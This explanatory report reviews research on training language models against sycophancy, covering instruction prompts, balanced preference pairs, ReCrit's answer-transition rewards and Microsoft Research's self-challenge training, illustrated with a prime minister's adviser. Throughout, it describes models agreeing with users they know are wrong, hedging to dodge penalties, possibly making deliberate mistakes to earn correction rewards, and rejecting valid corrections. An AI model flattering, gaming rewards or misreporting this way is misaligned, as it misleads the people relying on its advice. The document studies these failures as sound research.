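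In some prompts, the user stated a belief, either right or wrong. In others, the researchers also told the model to judge the facts independently of that belief. They did not train the models, so the results show the effect of asking a model not to be sycophantic.

The instruction often reduced agreement with wrong beliefs, but it also made some models less likely to commit to an answer. With reasoning switched off, adding the instruction changed 21.8% of DeepSeek's right answers and 20.9% of Doubao's to "uncertain", although the question and the user's wrong belief stayed the same. The table shows how often each model answered correctly, counting "uncertain" as not correct.

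| Model | No stated belief | User wrong | User wrong, instruction added | User right | User right, instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no reasoning | 53.3% | 51.7% | 54.4% | 57.0% | 55.9% |
| Qwen, reasoning | 61.3% | 56.1% | 63.3% | 71.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek, no reasoning | 51.5% | 47.4% | 47.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 56.7% | 54.8% | 51.6% | 63.9% | 57.2% |
| Doubao, no reasoning | 44.3% | 42.1% | 37.8% | 52.7% | 42.5% |
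| Doubao, reasoning | 62.8% | 63.0% | 58.5% | 73.1% | 69.5% |

When the user was right, the instruction reduced accuracy in all six settings. This isn't always a fault. Without the instruction, Qwen with reasoning scored 56.1% when the user was wrong and 71.0% when the user was right, so the user's belief strongly affected its answers. As intended, the instruction made the two scores nearly equal, at 63.3% and 64.4%, both slightly above its score when the user expressed no belief.

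By contrast, Doubao without reasoning answered "uncertain" about half the time when given the instruction, so it scored lower than it did with no stated belief, whether the user was right or wrong. The caution had some benefit when the user was wrong, as the share of correct answers among those it committed to rose from 66% to 75%. A prime minister might accept fewer answers in return for that accuracy when asking about dam safety, but if she asks whether the register covers the households, and the adviser had the right answer a moment ago, she loses a warning.

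Liu and colleagues suggest that expressing uncertainty may be a polite way to avoid contradicting someone. If so, an assistant could also easily avoid a penalty for agreement by hedging. Evaluators therefore need to count correct answers as well as wrong agreements.

### Balancing right and wrong users

The simplest remedy for over-correction is to include training examples in which the user is right. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, turned each trivia question into two preference pairs. In one, the user states a wrong answer and asks "Am I correct?", and the preferred reply disagrees and gives the right answer. In the other, the user states the right answer, and the preferred reply agrees.

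The balance removes the reward for always disagreeing with the user. If the user were mistaken in all 1,000 training pairs, a model could match every preferred reply that way. Because the user is right in 500 of them, always disagreeing matches only half the preferred replies, no better than always agreeing. To match them all, the model has to work out whether the user is right.

After this training, sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. These figures cover only cases where the user was mistaken, so a model that always disagreed would score even better. Developers who use the method should report both the fall in sycophancy and how often the trained model agrees with users who are right.

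Pandey's other experiments give some reason to think that models can learn the distinction. When he silenced a small set of attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, its agreement with wrong users rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging isolated statements hardly changed. The model could evidently still recognise false statements while agreeing with them. Training against sycophancy left the internal signal of falsehood largely intact, which suggests that the training changed how the model uses that signal.

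The experiments on opinions are less encouraging for a government adviser. Agreement on questions with no factual answer used many of the same attention heads as agreement on factual ones, but a nearly unrelated direction in the model's activations. An adviser that learns from trivia to correct a wrong capital city may therefore still agree that a plan is wise, though Pandey did not test this.

Balanced pairs also leave out evidence. The user only states a belief, so the model practises judging claims against what it already knows, but not deciding whether new evidence, such as an audit it has never seen, is a good reason to change its answer.

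### Rewarding the change of answer

Preference pairs show the model good replies, whereas reinforcement learning can reward what happens between its first answer and its second. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, sort each exchange into one of four transitions and give each its own reward:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
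| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

Xu and colleagues penalize a model ten times as much for abandoning a right answer as for sticking to a wrong one. They keep the second penalty small because a model often stays wrong when the question is too hard for it.

These rewards determine how sure the model should be before it changes its answer. Take a yes-or-no question, and let p be the chance that the first answer is wrong. Changing it earns p − (1 − p) on average, and keeping it earns 0.6(1 − p) − 0.1p. Changing is better when

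2.7p > 1.6, or p > 59%

Rewarding only the final answer would put this threshold at 50%, so ReCrit's rewards slightly favour the first answer. Raising the penalty for staying wrong to 0.4 would lower the threshold to 53% and make the model more likely to change its answer. When the researchers tried this, the model abandoned more right answers, as the calculation predicts, but it also corrected fewer wrong ones, which the calculation does not predict.

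During training, the researchers randomly choose whether the user's message challenges the answer, asks the model to check it, or expresses approval. The tone therefore doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. The messages also contain no information about the question, so the model can improve its answer only by re-examining its own reasoning.

Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models, with four and nine billion parameters, and tested them on chemistry, biology and earth science. Training raised average accuracy after the user's message from 38.2% to 51.5% in the smaller model and from 45.4% to 55.6% in the larger one. Most of this gain came from the models correcting their wrong answers. In earth science, the share of questions on which the smaller model did this rose from zero to 22.8%.

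But both models also abandoned correct answers more often than before in all three subjects. In chemistry, the smaller model did this on 6.0% of questions, up from 1.5%. If the prime minister's adviser behaved the same way, it would be more accurate overall but would withdraw valid warnings more often when she asked it to check.

The increase seems to come from the last part of the system. After the trained model gives its second answer, a separate model of the same size reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final answer. In tests that added the parts to the larger model one at a time, the transition rewards and related adjustments raised corrections from 2.8% to 8.1% of questions and reduced abandoned right answers from 2.7% to 1.7%. Adding the separate model raised corrections to 13.5%, but it also raised abandoned right answers to 4.6%. The rewards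 therefore did what Xu and colleagues intended. A reward for the final answer alone had raised both corrections and abandoned right answers by about one point, leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

The rewards could encourage an adviser to make a mistake on purpose and then fix it, because a model that corrects a wrong first answer earns 1.0, while one that is right throughout earns only 0.6. Xu and colleagues avoid rewarding this directly by training only the second answer. However, the same model produces both answers, so this training could still affect the first. First-answer accuracy fell slightly on all three subjects in the smaller model but held steady or rose in the larger one, so there is no clear sign of the problem so far.

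ReCrit needs an answer key to tell the four transitions apart, and Xu and colleagues limit their claims to questions with fixed answers. The method also can't teach the adviser how to treat the prime minister's audit, since its training messages never contain evidence. To teach that, developers would need conversations in which users bring sound evidence, misleading evidence or only insistence, both when the adviser's first answer is right and when it is wrong. Training would then not consistently reward either holding firm or giving way, and the adviser would have to read the audit to decide which to do.

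## Microsoft Research's self-disagreement training

At Microsoft Research, Abbasloo and Cheng trained a model against challenges that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so it can't do well by always holding firm or always giving way. The model writes the challenges itself but is not rewarded for them, unlike the critics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Three turns by one model

In the first turn, the model answers a question with a known answer, such as a mathematics problem or a multiple-choice science question. In the second, the same model acts as a challenger. It sees the question and the answer in a separate context and is told to dispute the answer's strategy, decisions and reasoning "even where they appear correct". In the third, the model returns to the original conversation, judges whether the challenger's answer is correct, and gives its own final answer.

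These turns match the thesis, antithesis and synthesis of dialectics, a philosophical tradition in which a position develops by meeting opposition. Abbasloo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning in LLMs*, used the same three steps to test models before Microsoft Research used them to train one.

The instructions for the third turn attribute the objection to "one other agent" observing the answer. The model therefore judges assigned dissent without being told that it was assigned, much like the participants in Nemeth's experiments who mistook a script for a sincere opinion.

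For training, the researchers kept the 476 of 2,629 questions that the untrained model got right in more than 5% but at most 60% of its attempts. The model would seldom have a right answer to defend on harder questions, or a wrong one for an objection to correct on easier questions.

### Why the objection earns nothing

The same model answers and objects, so rewarding it for the whole exchange would encourage weak objections, which make it easier to keep a right answer and earn the reward. Abbasloo and Cheng therefore leave the objection out of the training, which they say removes "any route by which it could learn to soften its challenges". They also hide the answer key from the model while it objects, so it can't use the key to decide when to concede.

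Not rewarding the objection also avoids the opposite problem, the quibbling that Kenton and colleagues saw in a critic rewarded for persuading its judge. The objections can still change during training because the same model writes the other two turns, which are rewarded.

An objection that earns no reward is still assigned, since the instructions require the model to attack right answers as readily as wrong ones. If the model would endorse the answer when asked neutrally, its objection is also manufactured. The researchers want such objections because a model that met opposition only when it was wrong could learn to give way every time. The objections do little harm here because they are practice material, and nobody acts on them before the model has reached its verdict. That protection would be missing if a prime minister received them as advice.

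### The reward

For each exchange, the model earns

R = β × (final answer right) + 0.4 × (ruling right) + (first answer right) − 0.5 × (gave in) − 0.5 × (stubborn)

Each bracket is 1 if its description is true and 0 otherwise. The model gave in if its first answer was right and its final answer is wrong. It was stubborn if its first and final answers are both wrong and the challenger's is right. The multiplier β is 2 when the first answer and the challenger's answer are both wrong, and 1 otherwise. If the program can't read the first answer or the ruling, the whole reward becomes −0.75, so the model can't avoid ruling.

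The table works out five outcomes, assuming that the model's ruling is consistent with what it does next.

| Outcome | Ruling on the challenge | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a right answer against a wrong challenge | Incorrect (true) | 1 + 0.4 + 1 | 2.4 |
| Gives up a right answer to a wrong challenge | Correct (false) | 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accepts a valid challenge | Correct (true) | 1 + 0.4 | 1.4 |
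| Refuses a valid challenge | Incorrect (false) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Finds the right answer when both were wrong | Incorrect (true) | 2 + 0.4 | 2.4 |

A model that gives up a right answer still earns 0.5, because it has already earned 1 for its first answer. Its best response to a challenge depends on the difference in reward between keeping its answer and switching. Keeping a right answer earns 1.9 more than giving it up, and accepting a valid challenge earns 1.9 more than refusing it. If exactly one of the two answers is right, the model therefore does best by switching whenever the challenger's answer is more likely to be right than its own.

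The equal penalties produce this balance. Without the penalty for stubbornness, accepting a valid challenge would earn only 1.4 more than refusing it, and the model would do best to switch only if the challenger had more than a 58% chance (1.9/3.3) of being right. Abbasloo and Cheng argue that penalising the model only for accepting invalid challenges would "buy stability at the cost of revisability".

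An earlier paper, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), found that training a model only to resist persuasion left it unable to accept right answers, while training it only to accept persuasion made it worse at resisting wrong ones. Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off, which sometimes persisted even when they trained for both.

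The Microsoft researchers also tried a stubbornness penalty of 2 instead of 0.5, which lowers the switching threshold to 36% by the same calculation. The model accepted 6.5 percentage points more of the valid challenges but kept 5.3 points fewer of its right answers, so the average of the two rates hardly changed. Developers could adjust the penalties for a principal who loses more from one kind of mistake than the other, but this change did not make the model better at telling good challenges from bad.

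As with ReCrit, a reward for corrections could encourage deliberate mistakes, which Abbasloo and Cheng had seen in their own system. Under this formula, a model that is right throughout and rules correctly earns 2.4. The most it can earn after a wrong first answer is also 2.4, so a deliberate mistake has no advantage. First answers did not get worse during training.

### Results on both sides

The researchers trained and tested two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-2 9B. The main test used 327 questions and 17 challengers, which ranged from small open models to GPT-5.6 Sol and included the model being tested. The first row of the table covers cases where the model was right and the challenger was wrong, and the second row covers the reverse.

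| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Gemma-2 9B before | Gemma-2 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the right answer | 53.3% | 88.9% | 25.1% | 89.5% |
| Accepted the valid challenge | 84.1% | 53.3% | 93.2% | 55.4% |

Both models became much better at keeping right answers but much worse at accepting valid challenges. This kind of adviser would reject a sound correction from the prime minister nearly half the time.

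Abbasloo and Cheng still count the change as better discrimination because they do not think the untrained models discriminated much. The untrained Gemma accepted 93.2% of valid challenges but also gave up three quarters of its right answers when the challenger was wrong, which is close to changing its answer whenever anyone objects.

The untrained models lost accuracy by deferring to the challenger. Against Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the untrained Qwen3-8B finished with 50.6% of its answers right, but would have scored about 68% if it had ignored the challenger. After training, it scored 72.8%. The trained models also stayed correct more often under repeated pressure. In a separate test in which the models argued against themselves for three rounds, Qwen3-8B was right in all three rounds on 70.0% of questions, up from 50.2% before training.

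The trained model might keep more of its right answers simply because it is less likely to change any answer, so the researchers had three other language models rate its reasoning without seeing the answer key. Among comparable cases in which both the trained and untrained models kept their answers, the share with poor reasoning was 20.2% for the untrained model and 12.6% for the trained one. These ratings can identify a reply that makes no real case for its answer, but a high rating does not guarantee sound reasoning.

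### Better discrimination or more caution

A model that only became less likely to change its answers would also hold more and yield less, so the researchers use odds ratios to test for this. After training, Qwen3-8B kept a right answer 88.9% of the time and failed to adopt the challenger's right answer 46.7% of the time. Those are odds of 8.0 to 1 and 0.88 to 1, a ratio of 9.1. A model whose responses didn't depend on which side was right would have the same odds in both cases, and so a ratio of 1.

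Training raised this ratio from 6.0 to 9.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 4.6 to 10.6 for Gemma. Even before training, then, both models were somewhat discriminating, although they gave in readily.

The researchers also ask whether the trained models simply gave better first answers and so met fewer challenges they deserved to lose. They sort the questions into four situations, in which only the model, only the challenger, both or neither had the right answer. Final accuracy is the share of questions in each situation multiplied by the model's success rate there, added over all four. The change in accuracy then splits into two parts:

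situations = change in each share × the untrained model's success rate

skill = the trained model's share × change in each success rate

By this measure, skill accounts for 11.08 of the 12.3 points Qwen3-8B gained and 14.83 of the 15.4 points Gemma gained. None of the other training methods the researchers tried clearly improved skill.

The split is weaker evidence than it looks, because skill as measured here includes caution. When exactly one side was right, that side was Qwen3-8B's first answer about three times out of four. A version that never changed its answer would therefore have gained about 8 points of skill over the untrained model without judging any challenge.

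For Gemma, the result also depends on which model's success rates the formula uses. Training raised the share of Gemma's first answers that were right on this test from 40% to 58%. The formula weights that improvement by the success rates of the untrained model, which abandons most of its correct first answers, so the improvement counts for very little. If the trained model's success rates are used instead, situations account for about 12 points of the gain and skill for only 3. For Qwen3-8B, the same substitution leaves about 9.5 points attributed to skill.

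In a fairer comparison, the researchers gave every model the same first answers and the same challenges, so that only the decision differed. The results support their claim: training roughly doubled Qwen3-8B's odds ratio and more than tripled Gemma's. A copy of Gemma trained only for accuracy gave equally good first answers on nine public benchmarks but judged the fixed challenges about as badly as the untrained model, so better knowledge of the subject doesn't explain the gains.

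These results make it possible to estimate how much of the change was caution. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out the standard method, which comes from signal-detection theory. If H is how often a model accepts valid challenges and F is how often it gives up right answers,

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. The first number, d′, measures how well the model tells valid challenges from invalid ones, and c measures its reluctance to switch. The middle row for each model in the table below is a calculation of what would have happened if training had changed only c.

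| Same first answers and challenges | Right answers kept | Valid challenges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.4% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, more caution only (calculated) | 86% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 89.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 24.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, more caution only (calculated) | 81% | 48% |
| Gemma-2 9B, trained | 89.4% | 63.0% |

Caution can explain most of the increase in right answers kept. But the trained models do better than the calculation on both sides at once, by 4 and 7 points for Qwen3-8B and by 9 and 15 for Gemma, which caution alone can't explain. These figures are approximate because the calculation assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width.

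The researchers also tried making the untrained models more cautious directly. When they told Qwen3-8B to change its answer only if the opposition proved it wrong beyond doubt, the share of right answers it kept rose to just 59.5%. On the nine benchmarks, they biased both untrained models towards their first answers until the models switched as rarely as the trained ones. The average of the two rates was still 7 to 18 points lower than after training.

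Whether the prime minister should want this tradeoff depends on who challenges her adviser. Based on the fixed-exchange figures, and counting only disputes in which one side is right, the trained Qwen3-8B does better overall than the untrained version when fewer than about 58% of challenges are valid. For Gemma, the threshold is 68%. If most challenges come from experts who speak up only when they have found a mistake, the untrained version could serve her better. Something similar happened when Gemma faced GPT-5.6 Sol, the challenger against which the untrained Gemma scored highest. Training lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.3% to 72.3%, while always adopting GPT-5.6 Sol's answer would have given the untrained model about 76%.

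### An objection that ignores the answer

To test whether the content of the objections mattered, the researchers replaced them with a purely ritual objection, using the same passage for every answer. The passage said that the solution lacked rigour and might contain an oversight, and it urged the model to start again.

Training on a ritual objection raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the nine benchmarks by 2.70 points, a little under half the 5.90-point gain from the full method. In these tests, each model argued against itself before giving its final answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) may explain the smaller gain. It finds that an uninformative challenge can prompt a model to correct itself if it has room to reason before answering.

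The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of content. The fixed passage never proposes an answer, so the grading program counted it as wrong every time. The model could earn the reward for its ruling by always rejecting the passage, and the stubbornness penalty never applied. The model therefore had no practice at accepting a valid challenge, which may account for some of the missing 3.2 points.

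In another version, the larger Qwen3-14B wrote the objections. The gain was 5.09 points, not clearly different from the gain when the model argued with itself. A stronger opponent evidently isn't necessary, at least on these questions, so developers don't need to run a second model throughout training.

Including objections in training is not enough, however. After training that ran the full exchange but rewarded only the first answer, Qwen3-8B gave up a right answer on 14.0% of all questions when it argued against itself, compared with 10.3% before training and 1.0% with the full method. When training required a ruling but did not reward it, the figure was 2.9%, so most of the improvement did not depend on rewarding the ruling.

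Rewarding the model's rulings may have made it slightly too firm. On the fixed exchanges, the model whose rulings were rewarded kept 6.2 points more of its right answers than the model whose rulings were not, but it accepted 7.6 points fewer valid challenges. One possible reason is that the challenger was wrong in about 60% of the training exchanges, so rejecting the challenge was usually correct.

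### What the model's objections were like

The challenger sometimes endorsed the answer it was instructed to attack. Over 256,000 training exchanges, it reached the right answer in 43% of cases where the first answer was also right, and so agreed with it. In the other 57%, it argued for something wrong or failed to give a right answer. Where the first answer was wrong, the challenger found the right one 38% of the time. The model therefore had plenty of practice with both valid and invalid challenges.

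Abbasloo and Cheng warn against reading much into how often the challenger disagrees, because a staged challenge produces disagreement just as a real one does. The same warning applies to a developer's report that an adviser now objects to, say, 30% of plans. The three models that rated the reasoning also rated the objections and classed 67% as substantive. Objections that expressed only general doubt or reached the same answer as the model did not qualify as substantive.

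The objections could also have grown weaker during training, which would make right answers easier to keep. To check this, the researchers had a frozen copy of the untrained Qwen3-8B write the objections. With these objections, the trained model got 73.2% of its final answers right, compared with 60.5% before training, so weaker objections do not explain the gain.

The trained model ruled in the challenger's favour about as often as the challenger was right. It did so on 41.8% of the training questions, where the challenger was right on 39.5%, and on 62.0% of a separate test, where the challenger was right on 60.4%. But an adviser could match the overall rate while misjudging many individual cases, for instance by noticing that a set of questions was easy and guessing that most answers to it were right. The tests with fixed challenges are better evidence that the model can tell which objections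 to accept.

### From weighing objections to raising them

The method depends on questions whose answers a program can match exactly, because the answer key determines whether the final answer and the ruling were right and which penalties apply. Most government plans have no such key, and Abbasloo and Cheng leave open whether the method could work without one.

The models were also small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers applied the method to four more models, and all of them gave up fewer right answers afterwards. The rates before training varied widely. Google's Gemma 3 12B gave up a right answer on 20.2% of questions before training and 2.6% after, while Qwen3-14B started at only 1.8%. Developers should therefore measure how often a model gives up right answers before they train it to keep them.

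No human principal took part. The challengers were language models presenting worked arguments, and the instructions always asked the model to assess the argument before giving its final answer. A prime minister might say only that she is disappointed with the advice, without giving an argument or asking the adviser to assess one. An adviser that is good at assessing written arguments against its answer might still give in to her displeasure.

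An adviser trained this way also probably wouldn't find more flaws by arguing with itself. On the nine benchmarks, arguing with itself lowered the untrained Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 53.3% to 50.0%. After training, the exchange no longer did damage, but it raised accuracy only from 55.6% to 55.9%. In the main test, when the first answer and the challenge were both wrong, the trained model found the right answer only 4.3% of the time, despite the double reward for doing so.

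The training mainly teaches a model to weigh objections that others raise, and gives it no reason to raise any itself. If the prime minister asks whether her plan is ready to announce, an adviser trained this way may still give her a schedule without mentioning the households missing from the register. Developers could run the opposing turn on every plan and show her the result, but it would produce objections to a sound plan as readily as to a flawed one, so she would have to rely on the adviser's ruling to know which objections to take seriously.
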